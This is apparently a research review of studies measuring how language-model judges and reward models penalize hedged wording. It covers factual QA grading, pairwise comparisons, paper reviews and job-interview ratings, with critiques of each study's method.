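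In EMBER, the certainty phrases serve as a control for rewording, because GPT-4o added them in the same way as the hedges. When GPT-4o judged GPT-4's correct answers, its acceptance rate fell by 1.5 points with a certainty phrase and by 19.0 points with a hedge. Unless GPT-4o made many more stray edits when it added hedges, the hedges themselves explain most of the difference.

### Hedges that withdraw the answer

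EMBER's 20 hedges are meant to express doubt without affecting whether the answer is correct. Three of them can do more than that. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" makes up 10.3% of the hedges, "seems unlikely" 6.7% and "I don't know" 4.4%, for a total of about 21%. Each can leave the answer in place or remove it, depending on where it goes, as these invented examples show:

| Hedge | The answer survives | The answer is gone |
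|---|---|---|
| I cannot provide a definitive answer | I cannot provide a definitive answer, but the capital of Australia is Canberra. | I cannot provide a definitive answer on whether the capital of Australia is Canberra. |
| Seems unlikely | The capital of Australia is Canberra, although that seems unlikely. | It seems unlikely that the capital of Australia is Canberra. |
| I don't know | I don't know, but the capital of Australia is Canberra. | I don't know if the capital of Australia is Canberra. |

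A judge should reject every sentence in the last column. Even the sentences in the middle column are odd, because the speaker disclaims an answer while giving it. Reber and colleagues give a similar example from film reviews, in which GPT-4o made a negative review positive by changing "worst movie" to "best movie" but kept the remark that the reviewer had kindly given the film a 2 instead of a 1.

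"Seems unlikely" is the worst of the three because it normally means "probably false". In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had Llama 4 Maverick read hedged statements and estimate how likely the speaker thought each was to be true. The model gave high probabilities for "almost certain" and low ones for "unlikely" and "probably not". A model judge that reads "seems unlikely" the same way will conclude that the speaker is denying the answer.

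The phrase "seems unlikely" probably got onto the list because of how researchers collected the hedges. EMBER took them from *Relying on the Unreliable*, in which Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models multiple-choice questions, mostly with a request to express their certainty, then searched the responses for typical phrases and counted them. One question asks how long a code the SHA-1 algorithm produces and offers 160, 512, 628 and 820 bits. A model might well say that 820 bits "seems unlikely" before choosing 160. It would be using the phrase to reject a wrong option, but EMBER attached the phrase to the answer itself.

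The 21% depends on which phrases one counts as changing the answer. "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" arguably leaves the answer intact, and excluding it lowers the share to 11%. A stricter reader might add "it is possible" (9.4%) and "it could be" (4.6%) to the original count, because "it is possible that the capital is Canberra" claims only a possibility. Including both would raise the share to 35%.

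### How much could three phrases explain?

The EMBER study reports its results for all hedges together, but the shares allow a rough upper limit. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in neutral form. Suppose it rejected every answer that received one of the three phrases and ignored all other hedges. Its acceptance rate would then fall by

0.214 × 92.7 ≈ 20 points,

and the actual fall was 19.0. The three phrases could therefore account for almost all of GPT-4o's penalty. They could also account for the 3 to 5 points that Llama-3-70B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo lost. Llama-3-8B is different: the same calculation gives a limit of about 20 points, and it lost 47, so at least 27 points must come from other hedges.

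The close match for GPT-4o may be a coincidence. Hedges from the same list lowered its scores on Bing's correct answers by only 6.6 points, so it can't have rejected every one of those answers that contained one of the three phrases. Sorting EMBER's public data by phrase would show whether the rejections are concentrated among answers with these three phrases.

### What the human checks show

EMBER checked GPT-4o's rewrites but edited only about 2% of the question-answering texts, or about 80 of the 4,000 hedged and confident answers. The phrase "seems unlikely" should appear in about 134 answers, which is 6.7% of the 2,000 hedged ones. Even if every edit had gone to this phrase, more than 50 answers would have kept GPT-4o's wording. Some of those may be acceptable, because GPT-4o could have placed the phrase where it didn't change the answer's meaning.

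The human graders provide better evidence for EMBER. In a typical sample of 100 hedged answers, about 18 would be correct and contain one of the three phrases. If the graders had read all of those as refusals or denials, their agreement with the original labels should have fallen by around 15 points. It fell by 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so most of these answers must still have looked correct to them.

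But the human graders' instructions may have encouraged this. The grading screen gave them the same goal as the model judges' prompt, but their written guidelines also told them to check whether each candidate answer "matches the correct answer". Someone checking for a match may look for "Canberra" and ignore the rest of the sentence. So the human test shows that people could find the right answer in the text, but not that every text still asserted it.

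*Relying on the Unreliable* includes a different human test. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities along with only the beginning of a chatbot's reply. The participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. These are the shares who relied on it:

| Beginning of the reply | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| I don't know, maybe it's | 4% |
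| I cannot provide a definitive answer, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| It could be | 8% |
| It is possible it's | 20% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I believe it's | 64% |

By this measure, "I don't know" is no worse than "I'm not sure", the most common hedge in EMBER. But the researchers added "maybe it's" to both, which makes it clear that an answer is coming. They did not test "seems unlikely".

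The table also shows how strong EMBER's hedges are. No EMBER hedge that also appears in this experiment persuaded more than 20% of participants to rely on the reply, and EMBER has nothing as mild as "I think" or "I believe". Its penalty may therefore not apply to the mild hedges common in ordinary writing. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) separates hedges by strength. The model that groups similar phrases for that study is instructed not to merge "probably" with "possibly". Reporting EMBER's results by strength would show whether judges react to any hedge or only to strong ones.

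### Other ways to check a rewrite

Researchers have several methods for keeping rewrites faithful, but most would not catch the change in meaning caused by adding a phrase like "seems unlikely". *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in model judges, inserts or rewrites marked parts of an answer and leaves every other word unchanged, which prevents stray edits but still allows a two-word insertion to reverse a sentence's meaning.

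Reber and colleagues test whether a rewrite changed only the intended feature by rewriting the answer again to change that feature back. If nothing else changed, this should restore the original score. When they did this for sentiment, a reward model's scores after two rewrites differed from the original ones, so something else had changed too. The same check on hedges would detect a rewrite that also corrected typos, but it would miss one that reversed the claim by adding "it seems unlikely that", because deleting that phrase restores the original sentence.

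A separate reader is more promising. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), a finance study, changes the tone of company transcripts and has Llama 3 70B score the original and new versions for confidence, sentiment and the strength of the company's guidance. The model also flags invented figures and false statements. For hedges, the reader could have the simpler task of identifying which city, if any, the text names as the capital.

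A reader checking the rewritten pairs should not have to say which answer is better. Zhou, Huang and colleagues had a second model make that judgment when they screened the pairs in JudgeBiasBench. If that model shares the bias toward confident wording, the screening removes the pairs in which such wording misleads a judge, and the measured effect will be too small.

### What the two studies settle between them

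PolyJudge-Uncertain shows that a judge with an answer key need not penalize hedges in single grading. It can't show that EMBER's penalty was a product of bad wording, because the studies differ in nearly every respect:

| | EMBER | PolyJudge-Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Five, including GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| Languages | English | English, Hindi, Hinglish, Bengali |
| Answers in single grading | Written by chatbots | Short, from templates |
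| Hedges | 20 phrases, mostly strong, inserted by GPT-4o | Minimal templates |
| Pairwise comparison | No reference, no ties | Reference, ties allowed |
| Correctness in pairs | One right, one wrong | Both right, both wrong, or one of each |

GPT-4o-mini may penalize hedges unusually little, or the templates may be unusually mild. Language could also affect the result. *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges and reward models scored identical content significantly differently across 23 languages. PolyJudge-Uncertain compares hedged and assertive answers within each language, so a judge that scores both equally lower in Hindi wouldn't create a false gap. But PolyJudge-Uncertain's combined results for all four languages can't replace a test of EMBER's English answers.

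The studies agree more closely on pairwise comparison. In both, hedged text does worst when the two answers are otherwise similar. GPT-4o-mini almost always preferred the assertive version of equally correct answers, and Llama-3-70B's preference shifted away from GPT-4o's outputs once they had hedges, in a test where both outputs could be right. Bad templates probably don't explain this preference, because it remained after the repair that removed the penalty in single grading. Neither study rules out that judges prefer a plain answer to any version of it with extra words.

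To separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording, GPT-4o-mini could grade EMBER's hedged answers and GPT-4o could grade those of PolyJudge-Uncertain. Some of these results may already exist, because EMBER's appendix lists GPT-4o-mini among the models used, though its results tables cover only the other five judges.

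## Which judge models are most and least affected?

Recent judges still favour confident text, some much more than others. When six of them reviewed research papers, hedging affected GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash least, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma3 and GLM4.7 most. Among 18 older judges that chose between chat responses, changes in assertiveness overturned between 6% and 68% of correct choices. Nobody seems to have published a test of hedging on the models released in autumn 2026.

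### The most recent judges tested

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had six judge models review 504 papers from the 2026 reviewing cycle of ICLR, a major AI conference. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hedged version of each paper. The judges read one version at a time and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Papers argue for their claims and have no answer key, so this task is much less like grading short factual answers than the tasks in EMBER and PolyJudge-Uncertain are.

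| Judge | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Same score | Average score, confident / hedged | Spread of repeated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6 / 3.5 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7 / 4.5 | 1.24 |
| Gemma3 (27B) | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL (235B) | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.49 |
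| GLM4.7 (358B) | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1 / 5.3 | 0.85 |

The last column is the standard deviation of a judge's scores when it reviewed the same paper ten times. All six preferences for the confident version are statistically significant, though Gemini's is only modestly significant (p = 0.01).

The study compares judges by dividing the confident version's wins by the other version's wins, which gives 7.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.9 for GLM4.7 and 1.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. This ratio understates the effect on noisy judges, because random variation produces wins for both versions and pulls the ratio toward 1. GLM4.7 had a middling ratio but the largest drop in average score, 0.8 points. Dividing each drop by the spread of repeated scores gives roughly 0.9 to 1 for Gemma3 and GLM4.7, 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.6 for Qwen3 VL and 0.2 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. GPT-5.5 and Gemini have the lowest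 values on both measures.

The effect on decisions also depends on how close a judge's scores are to the acceptance threshold, which the researchers set at 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. Gemma3 had a similarly strong preference but changed almost no decisions, because it scored nearly every paper well above the threshold.

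Most of the difference seems to come from a penalty for hedging. All six judges scored the hedged versions significantly below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. The hedging also weakened some claims about what the researchers had done, for example by replacing "evaluate" with "attempt to assess". Both of these may enlarge the penalty, but they don't explain why the judges differ, because every judge read the same texts.

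Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three judges on 500 pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common falsehoods. They had Llama-3.3-70B make the wrong answer in each pair assertive ("It is definitively established that...") and the correct one hesitant ("It is possible that..."). With a standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 99.0% of pairs, Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%.

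The wording therefore misled Claude Opus 4.6 in at most 5 pairs, and the other two judges in at most 36 and 38. The main results don't include the judges' accuracy on unaltered pairs, so some of these errors may have other causes.

Expressed confidence barely changed the scores from Claude Opus 4.6 in this test, but it strongly affected those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model of the same generation, in the review of papers. The models differ, but the difference in task plausibly explains much of the gap. A judge that can answer a factual question correctly can score the response without regard to tone, whereas the quality of a paper is a matter of degree, which leaves more room for tone to affect the score.

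### The assertiveness test in JudgeBiasBench

JudgeBiasBench compares more judges on one set of texts than either of these studies, but its models are older. Zhou, Huang and colleagues drew 500 pairs of chat responses from HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection in which people had marked the better response of each pair. They excluded pairs where the worse response was more than twice as long as the better one. Gemini-2.0-Flash then rewrote both responses so that the worse one sounded more assertive, and Gemini-2.5-Pro filtered the results, leaving 351 pairs.

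Two doctoral students checked 16 of the surviving pairs. They found that the rewrite had changed the assertiveness as intended in 15, and that the better response was still better in 15.

The table gives each judge's bias sensitivity rate for assertiveness (the correct choices that the rewrite overturned) alongside its accuracy on the unaltered pairs.

| Judge | Type | Bias sensitivity rate | Accuracy on unaltered pairs |
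|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General, reasoning | 5.9% | 87.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | General | 9.0% | 85.2% |
| o4-mini | General, reasoning | 10.3% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General, reasoning | 11.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 23.3% | 70.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | General | 35.3% | 67.5% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned to judge | 26.3% | 53.0% |
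| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | Fine-tuned to judge | 43.8% | 80.1% |
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned to judge | 45.5% | 67.0% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Fine-tuned to judge | 68.4% | 64.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 6.3% | 86.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 7.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM | Reward model | 18.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM | Reward model | 20.6% | 80.1% |
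| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | Reward model | 20.7% | 84.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 21.6% | 81.8% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 28.1% | 80.1% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate comes from about 18 overturned choices out of 306, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 9%. DeepSeek-R1's interval is about 8% to 16%. So the order of the four most robust general-purpose models is uncertain, but the gap between them and Prometheus is far too large to be chance.

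### What the rate gets wrong

Random flips inflate the bias sensitivity rate. Switches from wrong to right help to show by how much, but the study reports them only for all its biases together (twelve for general and fine-tuned judges, nine for reward models):

| Judge | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Rate over all biases | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 10.2% | 2.1 |
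| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 437 | 340 | 12.4% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 444 | 222 | 11.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,087 | 118 | 35.2% | 21.5 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 1,251 | 352 | 42.4% | 20.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 288 | 243 | 11.4% | 1.5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two counts are fairly close, so its rate probably exaggerates how far the rewrites pulled it toward the worse response. The gap between strong and weak judges is wider when measured by the drop in accuracy than by these rates. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is about 3.5 times Claude's, but its accuracy fell about ten times as much.

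Noise can't explain all the switches from wrong to right, because the Skywork reward model also has many of them. A reward model calculates its score from the text without random sampling, so the rewrites must have caused nearly all of those switches. Some rewrites may have accidentally made the better response clearer.

The filter probably adds to this. It kept only the rewritten pairs in which Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the response that people had preferred, and it was not applied to the original pairs. The 149 pairs it removed from the assertiveness test probably include many hard ones, so the published rates may be too low for pairs of ordinary difficulty.

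A low rate can also mean that a judge ignores both quality and tone. For example, a judge that always picked the first response would have a rate of zero if the order stayed the same. JudgeLM-7B was right on only 53.0% of the unaltered pairs, barely better than guessing.

*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of 25 judges, rewords the judge's instructions instead of the answers. To account for noise, it compares each judge's agreement across two wordings with its agreement when the same prompt is repeated. This correction can mislead. It made one judge seem less sensitive to wording inside an agent program than through a direct call, because the judge's agreement on repeated prompts had fallen even more than its agreement across wordings.

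### Are larger models more robust?

The general-purpose results in JudgeBiasBench fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have higher rates than the much larger Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, and larger judges were also more robust in EMBER's pairwise test. But the larger models in JudgeBiasBench also come from different developers and were trained differently, and several companies don't disclose their models' sizes.

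Zhou, Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all trained in the same way. The rate fell with size for judges that write out their verdicts but stayed about level for reward models. These results combine all the biases and come from models trained to resist them, so they may not describe how ordinary judges react to assertiveness.

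Size can't be the main cause of the differences, because the seven reward models in the table all have about 8 billion parameters, yet their rates range from 6.3% to 28.1%. The best of them is about as robust as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Newer judges show no clear trend with size either. Among the three open-weight models that reviewed papers, the preference ratio fell as size increased (6.0, 3.7 and 2.9), but GLM4.7, the largest, lost the most points. On TruthfulQA, gpt-oss-120b did no better than Gemma 4 26B. *JudgeSense* found that parameter count did not predict stability within a single model family, though it tested reworded instructions rather than hedges or certainty phrases.

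### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues attribute the low rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to their ability to reason at length before answering. Kimi-K2-Instruct weakens this explanation, because they do not count it among the reasoning models, yet its rate of 9.0% is lower than those of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Two reward models also have rates of 7% or less, though reward models write no reasoning. The reasoning models are also newer and more capable than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so comparing them with it can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

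A fairer test uses the same model with and without reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B trained to give its verdict directly had a rate of 14.3% over all biases. Three versions trained to reason first, each learning from a different teacher model, had rates of 10.8%, 12.1% and 14.1%. Reasoning therefore seems to help modestly at most, and EMBER's side experiment with reasoning had mixed results.

The kind of reasoning may matter more than whether there is any. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare two summaries, one of them reworded to sound more assertive. They tried three procedures:

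| Procedure | Increase in choices of the assertive summary (points) |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict and a brief explanation | 4 to 11 |
| Evaluate four criteria, such as accuracy and fluency | 8 to 14 |
| Write notes with quoted evidence, then score from the notes alone | 0 to 2 |

The ranges cover the five judges. Evaluating by criteria apparently made the judges more sensitive to assertiveness, perhaps because a confident tone earns extra credit for fluency. But the study reports no confidence intervals, and the first two ranges overlap. The printed criteria prompt also puts the verdict before the explanation and has no field for notes, although the paper describes the notes as coming first. The judges may therefore have given a verdict before writing any reasoning.

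The procedure with quoted evidence looks much better, but part of its advantage may come from a general tendency to declare ties. On equivalent summaries with no labels attached, judges that used it declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, while judges that gave a direct verdict almost never did.

### Does fine-tuning a model to judge make it worse?

Selene, Auto-J and Prometheus have three of the highest rates in JudgeBiasBench, well above those of the general-purpose models Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are similar in size or smaller. After the rewrite, Prometheus chose wrongly in more than two thirds of the pairs it had judged correctly before, more than random guessing would produce. Zhou, Huang and colleagues suggest that current fine-tuning may encourage judges to rely on superficial features.

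However, the judges have different starting models, so comparing their rates can't show what fine-tuning changed. Selene was fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, and its rate across all biases is lower than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's (23.9% against 31.6%). Fine-tuning may still have made Selene more sensitive to assertiveness, but the study doesn't give the unmodified model's rate for that bias.

Reward models are also trained to judge, and comparisons among them suggest that the training itself is the important factor. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has a rate of 21.6%, while the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has a rate of 6.3%, even though they share a developer, size and underlying model. The researchers attribute the V2 series' robustness to larger and better-filtered preference data, but the developer may also have changed other parts of the training.

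The underlying model seems to matter less. The V2 reward model based on Qwen3-8B has almost the same rate as the one based on Llama, 7.0%, while Qwen3-8B prompted directly as a judge has a rate of 17.7%. The two Qwen3-8B judges also differ in format, because the reward model scores each response separately and the prompted judge is given both.

### Is an accurate judge also a robust one?

Accuracy on unaltered pairs is only a rough guide to robustness. Across the 18 judges in JudgeBiasBench, more accurate judges tend to have a lower bias sensitivity rate for assertiveness (the correlation is about −0.66, calculated from the table). But three judges with the same accuracy, 80.1%, have rates of 20.6%, 28.1% and 43.8%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM is about 1 point less accurate than Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, yet its rate is three times as high.

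A judge's agreement with people is no safer a guide to how sensitive it is to hedging. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared the judges' scores for the original papers with those of human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the reviewers most, scoring 0.882 on the study's measure of agreement, while the reviewers scored 0.835 with each other. Sonnet also had the highest preference ratio for confident versions, so a developer who chose the judge that agreed most with people would have picked one of the models most sensitive to hedging.

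## What happens when the judge scores an argument and has no answer key?

Model judges without an answer key also score hedged texts lower, at least for job-interview answers and research papers. Seven judges rated hedged interview answers an average of 0.67 points lower on a five-point scale. Six judges gave hedged versions of research papers lower overall marks and lower marks for soundness and evidence. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests how model judges score essays, debate speeches or short arguments when only hedges are added.

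### Hedged answers in job interviews

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had models rate answers to interview questions for software engineers. They were concerned about fairness because earlier research on job interviews had found that women hedge slightly more than men (22.1 hedges per 1,000 words versus 20.3).

The researchers collected 100 questions in ten categories, such as problem solving, initiative and verbal communication. For each question they started from one good answer and had GPT-4o reword it with hedges such as "I think", "perhaps" and "sort of", which are milder than most of EMBER's. They then read the two versions side by side to check that both contained the same facts. (Elsewhere the paper describes both answers as written by people, so their origin is unclear.)

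In each simulated interview, a judge rated ten randomly chosen answers from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and depth, using a rubric but no reference answer. The answers in an interview were either all hedged or all confident, and each judge completed 20 interviews in each style.

| Judge | Hedged | Confident | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.44 | 3.74 | 1.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 3.07 | 0.65 |
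| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2.80 | 3.44 | 0.64 |
| Command R+ | 2.65 | 3.25 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.25 | 2.80 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 | 2.86 | 3.39 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.83 | 3.24 | 0.41 |
| Average | 2.61 | 3.28 | 0.67 |

The paper lists Phi-4's confident score as 3.89, which is probably a typo. A score of 3.39 fits both the overall average and the 0.530 gap the paper gives for Phi-4 elsewhere.

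The hedged answers scored about 20% lower than the confident ones. The abstract's figure of 25.6% seems to come from dividing the gap by the hedged average instead of the confident one. All seven judges scored the confident answers higher, and Llama-3.3-70B had by far the largest gap, although it is one of the two largest models. None of the seven is close to the frontier models of 2026.

After rating the answers, the judge chose between "advance", "advance with reservations" and "do not advance". It chose the two less favourable decisions more often for candidates with hedged answers, but the paper shows the shares only in a chart. The judge had its own ratings available when it decided, so these decisions are not independent evidence of a penalty. The paper also mentions a cutoff of 3.0 for advancing a candidate. By the averages in the table, hedged answers would fall below it with all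 seven judges, and confident answers would clear it with six.

Some of the gap may come from the content of the answers. When asked how they balance several projects, the confident candidate says they use task management tools, while the hedged candidate says they try to prioritize tasks and keep track of deadlines. The confident answer has an extra detail, and the rubric gives higher scores for depth and good examples. The paper also lists a low score from Phi-4 as a penalty for hedging, but the part of the answer it quotes is a plain definition of microservices with no hedge.

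Many of the hedged answers include "I try to", which limits what the candidates claim to do, not how sure they are of it. A candidate who says they try to take initiative is claiming less than one who says they always take it, so a judge of competence may reasonably score the two differently. In the verbal communication category, wording is part of what the judge is supposed to score. The study shows that hedged wording lowers ratings, but for some questions a lower rating is justified.

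### How tone becomes a judgment of competence

Kharchenko and colleagues also sorted the reasons that six of the judges gave for their hiring decisions, using 11 hedged and 11 confident interviews for each. These are the counts for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Remark in the judge's reasons | Hedged interviews (of 11) | Confident interviews (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answers | 0 | 8 |
| Good soft skills | 4 | 8 |
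| Poor communication skills | 2 | 0 |
| At least a basic technical understanding | 2 | 7 |
| Clear technical understanding | 0 | 5 |

The two styles were supposed to contain the same technical knowledge, but the judge found a clear understanding only in the confident candidates, and its written reasons praised some of them for "exceptional competency". With so few interviews, small differences are weak evidence. OLMoE praised strong technical knowledge in 5 confident interviews and 2 hedged ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

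The six judges' most common complaint was a lack of detail, which they raised in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. The researchers infer from the similar rates that the answers were equally detailed, so style must explain the difference in scores. This is weak evidence, because a complaint that a judge makes about nearly every candidate is little help in telling which answers have more detail.

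The reasons a judge gives may also not be what produced its scores. In the experiment by Tapwal and colleagues, making one of two summaries more assertive changed the judges' explanations even when their verdicts stayed the same. When the judges gave a verdict with a brief explanation, 48% to 67% of the explanations, depending on the judge, leaned toward the assertive summary. Similarly, an interview judge that cites missing detail may have scored the answer on its tone and then given a reason that sounds relevant.

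### Research papers, criterion by criterion

In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, the six judges that preferred confidently worded research papers also scored each paper from 1 to 4 for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. All six scored the confident versions significantly higher for soundness, significance and evidence, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored them significantly higher for clarity.

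The hedged version's lower score for evidence is the hardest result to defend. The instructions defined this criterion as whether the experiments "convincingly support the claims". Both versions reported the same experiments, and a hedged claim needs less support than a firm one. A judge that followed the definition should have given the hedged version the same score or a higher one.

The instructions also told judges not to give vague sections the benefit of the doubt, which might have encouraged a penalty for hedging. To test this, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a shorter prompt without that instruction for 126 of the papers. It gave the confident version the higher score 8.8 times as often as the hedged one, compared with 9.0 times under the full prompt. The instruction therefore can't be the main cause of the penalty, at least for this judge.

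Unintended changes in content are a more serious concern. The researchers compared each rewrite with its original using AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency that runs from 0 to 1. The confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged ones 0.895. Removing the hedges and certainty words raised the hedged versions' score only to 0.935, so the rewriting had probably changed something else too. The confident rewrites were not always faithful either. In one of the paper's examples, a statement that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content now says that it "preserves" the content, which turns a requirement into a claim that the researchers met it.

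Style doesn't always affect scores this widely. The researchers also made versions with vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native or non-native English speakers. Four of the six judges rated the native-style versions as slightly clearer, but their scores for soundness, significance and evidence hardly changed. The preference for confidence appeared among both the papers the conference had accepted and those it had rejected, and was significant for every judge except Gemini 3.5 Flash on the rejected ones.

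The fully rewritten versions differ in both hedges and certainty words. To separate the two, the researchers used automatic rules to add or remove one kind of word at a time, then had three judges score all 504 papers again. The table shows the percentage of papers whose score was higher with the change, followed by the percentage whose score was lower:

| Change | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
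|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
| Remove added certainty words from the confident version | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
| Add certainty words to the hedged version | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

Adding hedges lowered the scores from all three judges, but so did adding certainty words to the hedged version. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the two changes lowered scores by about the same amount, even though the rules added about six hedges per 1,000 words and only about two certainty words. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 penalized added hedges much more than added certainty words. Inserting words by rule can produce clumsy or contradictory phrases, such as "clearly may", and the judges may have marked those down.

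Rewriting a paper can also lower its score even when the new version is confident. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the original papers an average of 5.29, the confident rewrites 4.74 and the hedged rewrites 4.52. The hedged rewrites therefore scored 0.77 points below the originals, but the confident ones also scored 0.55 below. Comparing the two rewrites with each other leaves a gap of 0.22 points and avoids counting the effect of rewriting as a hedging penalty.

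### Essays, debate speeches and short arguments

The closest studies of debates and legal arguments did not vary hedging. Sternlicht and colleagues analysed the explanations that Llama-3.3-70B gave for its ratings of debate speeches. It described speeches by GPT-4.1 as the most coherent and clear, and the researchers suspect that a bias toward style contributed to those speeches' high scores. But the speeches came from different sources, including transcripts of people speaking aloud, so they also differed in content.

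*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tried to separate legal content from rhetoric. Two copies of the same model argued against each other before a model judge, and only one copy had the arguments from the original case. That copy won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, but the difference was significant in only one. Legal content seems to help, but the experiment can't show how much of the remaining variation comes from tone.

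Research on human readers suggests that the effect of hedging depends on what the judge is asked to score. Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, counted hedges in two collections of arguments. The first has about 5,300 arguments of up to 36 words. For each one, 15 to 17 people said whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech. The second comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users mark the comments that changed their minds.

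In the first collection, each additional hedge was associated with a quality score 0.011 points lower on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, each was associated with 3% higher odds of persuading the reader. Both correlations are small, and the number of hedges explains only about 0.3% of the variation in quality scores. Longer comments also tend to contain more hedges, and the hedge count includes some words that express no doubt, such as "should" in "I should have a right to decide".

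An earlier study of the same forum, *Winning Arguments* (2016), also found more hedging in persuasive comments and suggests that a softer tone may make an argument easier to accept. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) suggests the opposite, that readers may trust a confident style more. In that study, people and models tried to influence quiz-takers' answers, and the people used hedges about 40% more often than the models. It is therefore unclear whether hedges make an argument more or less persuasive even to human readers, and these studies can't replace a test of model judges.

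### Where the hedge sits in an argument

A short factual answer usually makes one claim, so a hedge can apply only to that claim. An argument has premises, a conclusion and an inference that connects them, and a hedge can apply to any of these. In this invented example, the same word moves from the first premise to the conclusion:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The 20 mph limit on Mill Road cut injuries by a third. The city's other main roads carry similar traffic. The city should therefore lower the limit on those roads too. |
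| Hedged premise | The 20 mph limit on Mill Road probably cut injuries by a third. The city's other main roads carry similar traffic. The city should therefore lower the limit on those roads too. |
| Hedged conclusion | The 20 mph limit on Mill Road cut injuries by a third. The city's other main roads carry similar traffic. The city should therefore probably lower the limit on those roads too. |

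In the neutral version, the author asserts that the limit caused the fall in injuries, that the other roads are similar, and that this is enough reason to act.

With the hedge in the premise, the author allows that something else, such as a mild winter, may have caused the fall, but still recommends the lower limit without reservation. This can make sense because lowering a speed limit is cheap, so a probable benefit may be reason enough. If the conclusion were a prediction that injuries will fall on the other roads, it would need a hedge too, because it would depend on the uncertain premise.

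An author who hedges the conclusion commits to the claim about Mill Road but not to acting on it everywhere, perhaps because slower traffic would delay buses. If injuries turn out to have fallen just as much on roads that kept the old limit, this author's claim is false, while the author who hedged the premise had allowed for that possibility.

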